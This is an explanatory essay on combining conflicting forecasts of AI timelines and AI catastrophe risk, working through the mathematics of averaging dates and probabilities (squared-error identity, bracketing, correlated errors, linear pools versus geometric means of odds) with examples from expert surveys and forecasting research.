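# Does averaging optimistic and pessimistic AI forecasts beat either camp?

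## Who are the optimists and pessimists, and what would it mean for their average to win?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human ability differ by decades, and some forecasters think AI is at least a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe as others do. A common response is to take a position in between. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds no group of forecasters especially reliable and so puts some weight on all of them.

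Averaging forecasts can help because the errors partly cancel when one forecast is too high and another too low. If both are too high, nothing cancels, and the average's error falls between theirs. Past forecasts can help to show which of these happens with AI, but only once it is clear who the opposing camps are and what would count as beating them.

### Speed and danger

People often use "AI optimist" both for someone who expects machines to outdo most professionals by 2028 and for someone who thinks AI will never do much harm. Those two people may agree on very little, so it is clearer to group forecasters separately by their views on speed and danger. On speed, a fast camp expects AI to reach human-level ability within a few years, and a slow camp expects it to take decades. On danger, a concerned camp gives AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and a sceptical camp gives it a very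 small one.

A forecaster can combine any view of how fast AI will progress with any view of how well it will turn out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. His forecast is about as bullish on speed as forecasts get, but it isn't hopeful. A forecaster can also expect slower progress and still be concerned. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) surveyed published AI researchers in 2023. The typical respondent gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even among the "net pessimists", 59% gave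 at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best current source on both divisions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to regularly survey more than 300 domain experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers). The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

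In mid-2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100, given different speeds of progress. A catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A month later, the same panel forecast that faster progress would also bring greater benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The date someone gives for human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they expect its effects to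 be good or bad.

The superforecasters and the public also don't fit on a single scale from optimist to pessimist. About 70% of superforecasters expect AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. But the superforecasters are also more worried about accidents and attacks. Their median forecast is a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public's is 35%.

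### How far apart the camps are on speed

Most arguments about speed concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as skilled people. For its April–May 2026 survey of LEAP, the institute defined AGI more precisely. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

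In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when that happens is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2039 and 2065 figures express uncertainty within the forecast, not the range of opinion among experts. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

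A forecaster who sees an 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, sees only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. That forecaster would not reach even odds until the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, is at the other end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The same people urge companies and governments to slow it, so they belong to both the fast camp and the concerned camp.

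Differences in wording don't explain the two-decade gap. The group defines its second milestone as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar for ability than LEAP's 90th percentile, though LEAP adds conditions on price and on the panel's agreement. Timing may explain some of the gap, because LEAP's experts answered about half a year before Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues did so mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that most of the acceleration came from AI itself. But before METR's estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

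New evidence need not bring the camps together, either. Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) at first endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with them. One objection is that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything, because it may require data from other fields that better research cannot speed up. METR's report gives people who already held this view no reason to drop it.

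Plenty of forecasts fall in between. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, the pooled user forecast on the website Metaculus was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The Metaculus definition of AGI is awkward because it requires some robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects.

Definitions like that can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers as an example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and people directed and checked. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but its median date for the full automation of labour, a milestone that sounds much the same, was 69 years later, in 2116. Anyone who averages two forecasts should first check that both are for the same event. But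 Sarma and colleagues also find that much of the disagreement is real, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### The forms a forecast takes, and how to score it

A forecast can be a quantity, a date, a probability or a full distribution, and LEAP has examples of each. One question asked for a quantity, the length of software task (measured in human working time) that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. Another asked for the date when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037, so the superforecasters expected the fastest progress on this question. The superforecasters also gave a 70% probability to a major harmful event.

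LEAP's ratings of AI's impact are full distributions, which spread 100% over all the possible outcomes. Panelists use a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (electricity), level 9 a technology of the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For AI in 2040, experts on average give 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for everything lower. Superforecasters give almost the same. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

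People usually summarise a set of forecasts by its mean or its median. The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, and the median is the middle forecast when they are sorted. If five people date AGI to 2028, 2031, 2035, 2050 and 2150, the median is 2035, but the mean is almost 2059 because the one very late answer makes it much later. Someone who answers "never" gives no date to include in a mean, but can still count as the latest answer when finding the median. With only two forecasts, the mean and the median are the same. A single forecaster can also have a median date, which is the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

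One can score a forecast of a quantity or a date by measuring how far it missed. A 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so probabilities need a different measure, such as the Brier score or the log score. Lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, so the same forecaster scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

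| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The bottom two rows matter for forecasts of catastrophe, because the camps' probabilities differ by such large factors. If the event happens, a 1% forecast and a 0.1% forecast get nearly the same Brier score, but the 0.1% forecast gets a much worse log score. The log score also works for full distributions. If AI turns out to be a level 8 technology, the experts score 1.05 for the 35% they gave that level, and if it turns out to be level 10, they score 2.21 for their 11%.

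Small differences in Brier score can separate the best human forecasters from the rest. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard as of October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, scored 0.101. A forecaster who gave about 72% to the right answer every time would score 0.081.

### Three standards for beating a camp

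If a fast camp predicts AGI in 2028 and a slow camp predicts 2050, their average is 2039. If AGI then arrives in 2030, the fast camp misses by 2 years, the slow camp by 20 and the average by 9. The average beats the slow camp but not the fast one, so whether it wins overall depends on the standard it has to beat.

(a) The average does better than a camp picked at random. Picking at random gives an expected miss of 11 years, so the average wins here. This standard is easy to meet, because the midpoint of two dates never misses by more than the camps' average miss, and it misses by less whenever the truth lies between the two dates.

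(b) The average does better than the camp that turns out to be closer. Here it fails, because it misses by 9 years and the closer camp misses by 2. This standard is hard to meet, but the average would have met it if AGI had arrived in 2036, when the camps would have missed by 8 and 14 years and the average by 3. The average can't meet it on a single yes-or-no event, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and the average of two different probabilities lies between them, so one camp is always closer. Averaged probabilities can beat both camps only over many questions, with each camp closer on some of them.

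(c) The average does better than the camp a reader would have picked in advance. This comparison is the one that matters in practice, because readers must choose before they know which camp is closer, and few would choose by tossing a coin. The result can depend on how well the reader picks. Suppose she picks the closer camp with probability *p*. If AGI arrives in 2030, her expected miss is 2*p* + 20(1 − *p*) years, so the average, which misses by 9 years, does better as long as *p* is below 11/18, or about 61%. Above that, her own pick does better in expectation. If AGI arrives in 2036, the average does better however well she picks.

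The value of averaging depends largely on whether there is a reliable way to pick the more accurate camp. Judging by knowledge of the subject favours domain experts and the staff of AI companies, though company leaders also have funds to raise and products to sell. Forecasting record favours superforecasters, but most of them know less about AI, and they earned their records on short-range questions. In 2022 the choice would have made little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and domain experts on 38 questions they answered that year and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The choice would have mattered more for AI progress over the past year and a half, which superforecasters were among the worst at anticipating, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress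 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

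## When is the average of two numbers closer to the truth than the better of the two?

For quantities and dates, the squared error of the average of two different forecasts is always lower than the expected squared error of a camp picked at random, standard (a). On a single question, the average beats the closer camp, standard (b), only if the truth falls in the middle half of the gap between the two forecasts. Whether it beats the camp a reader would have picked, standard (c), depends on how unequal the camps are, how often they err together and how well the reader picks. The next section covers probabilities, which behave differently.

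### The squared-error identity

Suppose two forecasts miss the truth by *x* and *y*, counting a forecast that is too high as a positive error and one that is too low as a negative error. Their average misses by (*x* + *y*)/2, and multiplying out the square gives:

((*x* + *y*)/2)² = (*x*² + *y*²)/2 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

The first term on the right is the mean of the two squared errors, which is the expected squared error of a forecast picked at random. The second term is a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, because the truth cancels out of *x* − *y*. This term is positive whenever the forecasts differ, so the average always meets standard (a) on squared error.

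In the earlier example, the fast camp predicts AGI in 2028 and the slow camp predicts 2050. If AGI arrives in 2030, their squared errors are 4 and 400, with a mean of 202. The gap between the forecasts is 22 years, and a quarter of its square is 121. Subtracting 121 from 202 leaves 81, which is the squared error of the average forecast, 2039, because it misses by 9 years.

The identity holds for any number of forecasts, with their variance replacing the quarter of the squared gap. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies a version of it to groups of AI forecasters and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

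Disagreement between the camps helps the average only for a given level of individual accuracy. If the slow camp moved its forecast to 2070 and AGI still came in 2030, the subtracted term would rise from 121 to 441, but the camps' mean squared error would rise by more, from 202 to 802. The average would then miss by 19 years instead of 9.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures error. It holds for any convex measure, where each further year of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the year before. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) points out that real penalties are often not convex, in which case the average can do worse than a random individual. Suppose a forecast is useful only if it falls within five years of the truth. If AGI arrives in 2030, the average is never useful, but a randomly picked camp is useful half the time.

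### Bracketing and the three-to-one rule

Two forecasts bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. The term comes from *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), which notes that when two judges bracket the truth, averaging their estimates must beat the average judge on any convex measure of error. Without bracketing, the average's error equals the mean of the two errors, so averaging beats the average judge only on measures like squared error, which penalise large errors more than proportionally.

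The average of two forecasts can beat the better one only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If both are on the same side, the average lies between them and so is further from the truth than the better one. If they are on opposite sides, with a smaller miss *s* and a larger miss *L*, the average misses by (*L* − *s*)/2, which is less than *s* only when *L* is less than 3*s*.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate the rule with a true value of 100 and a first estimate of 110. If the second estimate is 80, the average is 95, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. If the second estimate is 70, its error is three times that of the first, and the average of 90 is only as close to the truth as 110. If the second estimate is 120, its error is the same size as that of 80, but it is also too high, like the first estimate, so the average of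 115 is further from the truth than 110.

The average is closer to the truth than the better forecast when the truth lies between the two forecasts and is more than a quarter of the gap away from each. For forecasts of 2028 and 2050, the truth would have to fall between mid-2033 and mid-2044.

| AGI arrives in | Fast camp (2028) misses by | Slow camp (2050) misses by | Average (2039) misses by | Closest |
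|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 23 years | 12 years | Fast camp |
| 2030 | 2 | 20 | 9 | Fast camp |
| 2036 | 8 | 14 | 3 | Average |
| 2042 | 14 | 8 | 3 | Average |
| 2048 | 20 | 2 | 9 | Slow camp |
| 2060 | 32 | 10 | 21 | Slow camp |

In the last row, both camps' dates are too early. The average still meets standard (a) on squared error, with 441 against a mean of 562 for the two camps, but it misses by 21 years, more than twice the slow camp's miss.

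If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any point between the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, their average would be closer to the true date than either forecast half the time. Any chance of AGI arriving outside this range would lower that share, so the result depends heavily on how often the true date falls between the two forecasts.

Two guesses may bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, less often than one would guess. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th centuries, and the students' first guesses were typically off by about 131 years. Guesses from two different students, who had not conferred, bracketed the true date only 17.6% of the time. Averaging a student's guess with a random other student's still cut the error by about 7%. When students guessed again, their own two guesses bracketed the truth 7.9%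 of the time, and averaging them cut the error by 0.3%. When they first had to think of reasons they might be wrong, their two guesses bracketed the truth 13.6% of the time, and averaging cut the error by 4.1%.

### From one question to many

Over many questions, "the better forecaster" means the one with the smaller typical error, and the average can beat that forecaster overall while losing on plenty of single questions. Here the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose for now that neither forecaster is biased, so each is too high about as much as too low. Call the better one's typical error *σ*₁, the worse one's *σ*₂ and the correlation between their errors *ρ*. The average's expected squared error is then:

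(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)/4

The average beats the better forecaster when this is less than *σ*₁². Writing *k* for the ratio *σ*₂/*σ*₁, the condition becomes *k*² + 2*ρk* < 3, or:

*k* < √(*ρ*² + 3) − *ρ*

For independent errors, Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give the variance of the average as a quarter of the sum of the two variances. They find that the average no longer beats the better of the two once one variance is three times the other. This is a standard deviation ratio of √3, or about 1.73, which matches the formula at *ρ* = 0.

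The table shows the limit for other correlations and how much averaging reduces the typical error when the two forecasters are equally good, which is when averaging helps most.

| Correlation of errors | Average beats the better forecaster if the ratio of typical errors is below | Cut in error if both are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
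| 0.85 | 1.08 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

At a correlation of −1, the two forecasters bracket the truth on every question, and the formula reduces to the three-to-one rule. If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, independent forecasters bracket the truth half the time, and the students' bracketing rate of 17.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The table includes a row for that correlation, though the match is rough because the students' errors may not fit those assumptions. At 0.85, a forecaster needs to be only about 8% more accurate than the other to beat the average.

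Averaging helps more on other tasks. Jack Soll, a decision researcher at Duke University, asks his classes to estimate the dollar value of the nickels that fit in a large water bottle. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, a random individual's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two people's guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Adding a second person cuts the error by 22%, close to the 29% that independent errors would give.

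### Why shared bias defeats the method

The formula assumed that neither forecaster leans in one direction. Suppose instead that both camps tend to be 10 years too early. Around that bias, one camp's forecasts scatter by 5 years and the other's by 15, independently of each other. Their typical errors are then 11.2 and 18.0 years, a ratio of 1.61. If the camps were unbiased with the same typical errors, the average would win, at 10.6 years. With the shared bias it misses by 12.7 years and loses to the better camp, because averaging shrinks the scatter and leaves the 10 years untouched. (The formula still works if one measures the correlation around zero error instead of around each camp's own mean, so that a shared bias counts as correlation. Here that correlation is about 0.5, and the limit drops to 1.30.)

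Asking more people from each camp doesn't solve this. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), adding people reduces the error of an average only as far as the bias in the whole population's beliefs. Errors that are correlated across questions have a similar effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a formula, which it traces to the statistician Leslie Kish, in which *N* correlated forecasters are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to about two independent ones.

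Picking only people with good records doesn't remove shared errors either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) uses data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, covering 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions. Among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors had been independent.

The same data hint at where shared errors come from. Forecasters given the same randomly assigned training were no more likely to be wrong together than those given different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The teams may not have been random, so people who already thought alike may have ended up together. Still, the difference suggests that for AI forecasts, shared information is a bigger worry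 than shared methods. The fast and slow camps look at many of the same measurements and can read each other's arguments, so a wide gap between their dates doesn't show that the truth lies between them.

A known bias is much less of a problem. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom* describes a study by Whalen and Yeung (2015) in which crowds underestimated the revenue of every film they were asked about. The researchers measured this bias on some films, then raised the crowd's estimates for other films, which made those estimates much more accurate. This correction required past films with known revenues. There are no past AGI arrivals to measure bias against, so the nearest substitute is forecasts of other technologies and of smaller steps in AI.

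### Averaging against picking a camp

Standard (c) brings in the reader's own judgement. Suppose she picks the more accurate camp with probability *p*, and has no further insight into which one will be closer on a given question. Her expected squared error is *pσ*₁² + (1 − *p*)*σ*₂². Comparing that with the expression for the average shows that averaging does better as long as:

*p* < (3*k*² − 1 − 2*ρk*) / (4(*k*² − 1))

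If one camp's typical error is twice the other's and their errors are independent, the average is less accurate than the better camp. But a reader would still have to pick the better camp more than 92% of the time to beat the average. That threshold falls to 75% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 63% at 0.85. So the case for averaging over picking is strong when the camps' errors are independent and fairly weak when they are highly correlated.

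Soll and Larrick (2009) modelled this comparison more fully, using three inputs: how much two judges differ in ability, how likely the reader is to detect the difference, and how much the judges' information overlaps. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, averaging does better in most cases. Choosing one judge does better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and its advantage is greater if the judges share a bias. In the experiments, people who often averaged mostly did better than people who often chose.

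Detecting the difference can be difficult even with a published record. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of a panel of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, Sohn's forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. How far a recent record helps with AI is a question for a later section, as is the option of giving the camps unequal weights. (*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that plain averages often beat complicated weighting schemes.)

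Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues make the broadest claim for averaging in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014). They call a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a lower expected squared error than a member drawn at random. The draw can favour more skilled members, so the definition covers a reader who picks better than chance. They derive a general condition for wisdom that allows for any amount of bias, scatter and correlation, and conclude that crowds usually meet it. According to the abstract of the full paper, a reader would have to pick a highly skilled judge "nearly deterministically" to expect to beat the simple average.

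They also find that a crowd gains most over its members when their errors are as negatively correlated as possible, not when they are independent. Adding a less skilled member who errs in the opposite direction can therefore help more than adding another good one who errs like the rest. This is the best argument for listening to both AI camps instead of to two members of the more impressive one.

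But a crowd can be "wise" in this sense without being particularly accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which people made systematically biased predictions, and found that the crowd was still wiser than its members but not particularly accurate. Their general results also don't mean that two camps are enough. For a pair whose errors correlate at 0.85, the 63% above is far from near-certainty.

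### Why people undervalue averaging

Larrick and Soll ran four experiments on what people think averaging does. Participants reasoned from summary figures in the first, from specific pairs of estimates in the second, and about averaging in general in the third. In all three, many wrongly thought that averaging two people's estimates gains nothing over picking one of the two at random. The mistake became less common as bracketing became more frequent and when the researchers made it easier to see. In the fourth experiment, the researchers traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference.

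Mannes and colleagues later measured how common the belief is. They told 96 American adults about a committee of five people whose forecasts of film attendance were off on average by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people respectively. Asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30. That is the largest error the average could have, and it would occur only if the five forecasts never bracketed the true attendance.

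The way people use advice fits this belief. In one of Soll and Larrick's studies, as reported by Mannes and colleagues, people who saw another person's estimate kept their own 36.1% of the time, switched to the other person's 10.0% of the time, and took something close to the average only 17.5% of the time. Bednarik and Schultze report that across four experiments, people chose one estimate in nearly half of cases and averaged in about a fifth. In most of the remaining cases, people combined the two estimates with unequal weights.

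The Fuqua School describes ongoing research by Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei in which participants imagined hiring four consultants to predict a company's value. Those who saw only the consultants' backgrounds preferred a varied group. Those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who agreed, although averaging gains little when predictions agree.

A large gap between two numbers can also lead people to average them. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, had 285 students answer 20 general-knowledge questions twice and then give a final answer. The further apart a student's first two answers were, the more likely the student was to combine them, apparently as a hedge against a large error. Students who did something else did not beat their own average. People may average AI forecasts that are decades apart out of the same instinct. This makes sense under squared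 error, because the gain from averaging over picking one forecast at random grows with the gap.

### Averaging logarithms instead

So far, error has meant the difference between the forecast and the true value, however large that value is. For quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, it often makes more sense to measure the factor by which a forecast missed. The matching average is the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the forecasts and converting back. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product.

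Suppose one forecaster expects AI to manage two-hour software tasks by some date, another expects fifty-hour tasks, and the true figure is eight hours. The ordinary average, 26 hours, is off by 18 hours, while the lower forecast is off by only 6, so averaging fails standard (b). The geometric mean, 10 hours, is too high by a factor of 1.25, while the two forecasts are off by factors of 4 and 6.25. In this example, the geometric mean is also closer than either forecast in plain hours, with an error of 2 hours.

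All the results above carry over to this scale if "error" means the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and truth. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* uses that measure because it makes errors on very different quantities comparable, and because people seem to represent numbers logarithmically. Another reason to use logarithms is that people's raw estimates tend to bunch at the low end with a long tail of high ones, and *Crowd control* notes that the logarithms are much closer to symmetric.

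Averaging dates on a log scale requires counting years from now, because taking logarithms of the calendar years 2028 and 2050 gives almost the same result as the ordinary average, 2039. From 2026, the two dates are 2 and 24 years away, and their geometric mean is 6.9 years, or late 2032. If error is measured in years, the geometric mean beats both camps if AGI arrives between mid-2030 and mid-2041, and the ordinary average does so between mid-2033 and mid-2044. Both windows are 11 years long, so using logarithms makes the window earlier but no wider.

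The compromise date also depends awkwardly on the starting year. Counting from 2027 instead moves it about a year earlier, to late 2031, even though neither forecast has changed.

The geometric mean of two different numbers is always lower than the ordinary average. That helps when forecasters overestimate and hurts when they underestimate, as people tend to do with large quantities. In the data behind *Crowd control*, the logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. At that ratio, the median estimate for a true value of one million would be about 250,000. In an experiment on estimating the value of jars, *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* found that the geometric mean was further from the benchmark than the ordinary mean or the median in almost every comparison, though only slightly.

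Changing the scale also can't create bracketing. Taking logarithms keeps numbers in the same order, so two forecasts that are both too low in years are also both too low in logarithms, and no average of them will beat the higher one.

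## How should two conflicting probabilities or timelines be combined?

The average of two probabilities can beat the better camp, which is standard (b), only over many questions and never on a single yes-or-no question. There are several ways to average probabilities, and their results differ most when one forecast is close to zero, as the sceptical camp's is for AI catastrophe. Timelines also require choosing whether to average the camps' dates or their probabilities.

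### One question and many questions

Suppose one camp gives a 90% chance to each of two events, the other gives 10% to each, and only one of the events happens. Each camp scores 0.01 on one question and 0.81 on the other, for a mean Brier score of 0.41. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25 on each question, which is worse than one of the camps on each question but better than both camps overall.

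The Brier score is a squared error, so by the squared-error identity from the previous section, the average meets standard (a) on every question where the camps differ. The same is true of the log score because it is also convex.

Over a long series of similar questions, the share of events that happen plays the part of the true value. If a forecaster gives every event the same probability *p*, and a share *f* of them happen, the mean Brier score is:

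*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)²

The first term is the same for everyone, so the forecaster closest to *f* wins. The average of 90% and 10% beats both camps if between 30% and 70% of the events happen, which is again the middle half of the gap between the two forecasts. If 80% happen, the 90% camp does better, scoring 0.17 against 0.25 for the average.

AI catastrophe by 2100 is one question, not a series, so no average of the concerned and sceptical camps can meet standard (b) on it. An average could still meet standard (c). Suppose one camp forecasts 90%, the other forecasts 10%, and the event happens. A reader who picks one camp has a better expected Brier score than the average only if she has more than a 70% chance of picking the right one.

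### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

In a Forecasting Research Institute study discussed later, the concerned camp's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical camp's was 0.12%. Their ordinary average, called the linear pool, is about 10%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, a probability of 1.7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

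The linear pool is six times as high. It would equal 1.7% only if the concerned camp got 8% of the weight. The next table keeps the concerned camp's forecast at 20% and varies the other camp's.

| Sceptical camp's forecast | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.001% | 10.0% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 |

Under the geometric mean, a forecast close enough to zero pulls the result close to zero, whatever the other forecast is. Under the linear pool, it hardly matters whether the sceptics say one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the result can't fall below half the higher forecast. But a single forecast that is much too high can make the linear pool much too high as well. In a comment on the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine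 say one in 100 million and one says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

### What each rule assumes

The linear pool is the right calculation for someone who thinks one of the two camps is roughly right but has no idea which. For that person, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for this reason, and adds that expected gains and losses depend on probabilities, not log odds.

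Taking the geometric mean of two forecasts' odds is the same as averaging their log odds, and it treats each forecast as a summary of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis in computer science, explains why log odds suit this purpose. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's log odds equal her starting log odds plus the strength of her evidence. If two forecasters started from the same place, the average of their log odds is what a third person who also started there would believe on evidence of average strength.

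In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a 0.04% chance, with 49.98% for each of the others. The second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, but the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%, while the geometric mean gives it about 95%.

The low numbers deserve that much influence because each expert made an observation. No sceptic has made a comparable one about AI in 2100, and a very low probability can also come from having no special information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of 20 coin flips. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives any particular sequence about one chance in a million. If a second person gives one sequence 10%, only the second person is claiming to know something. The concerned camp could likewise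 argue that its 20% reflects special information.

Sometimes the more extreme forecaster does know more. Another comment on that essay describes a simulation in which experts look at the same unfolding evidence at different times. The later experts know more and tend to be more extreme, and averaging log odds beats averaging probabilities. But the more extreme forecaster isn't reliably the better informed one. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studies pairs in which one expert knows everything the other knows and more, and the reader can't tell which is which. It measures how much worse a rule's expected Brier score can be than that of someone who has all the evidence. The worst case is 0.0625 for the linear pool, at least 0.0714 for following whichever forecast is further from 50%, and 0.0225 for a rule designed for this problem.

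No rule for combining forecasts is safe without some assumption about the evidence behind them. Arieli and colleagues describe two experts who each have a clue that is useless alone but settles the question when combined with the other. Both experts say 50% when the right answer is 0% or 100%, and nobody who sees only their forecasts can improve on 50%.

Each rule also has a mathematical property that the other lacks. Linear pooling gives mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that the geometric mean of odds may not, using an example in which exactly one of three events must happen and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Applied to one event at a time, the rule gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Neyman's version rescales the results to add up to 100%,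 but they then depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the concerned camp splits its 80% for "no catastrophe" into 70% for harmless AGI and 10% for no AGI, and the sceptical camp splits its 99.88% into 30% and 69.88%. The pooled chance of catastrophe rises from 1.7% to 2.1%, although neither camp has changed its estimate of that chance.

The geometric mean handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both camps accept a finding that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives the same result whether the camps update first or the reader pools their forecasts first. The linear pool gives 16.8% if the camps update first and 18.3% if the reader pools first. The higher figure is correct for a reader who thinks one camp is right, because the finding also makes the concerned camp somewhat more likely to be the right one.

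The scores show what a reader risks with each rule:

| Forecast | Brier, catastrophe | Brier, none | Log, catastrophe | Log, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp, 20% | 0.640 | 0.0400 | 1.61 | 0.223 |
| Sceptical camp, 0.12% | 0.998 | 0.0000 | 6.73 | 0.001 |
| Camp picked at random (expected) | 0.819 | 0.0200 | 4.17 | 0.112 |
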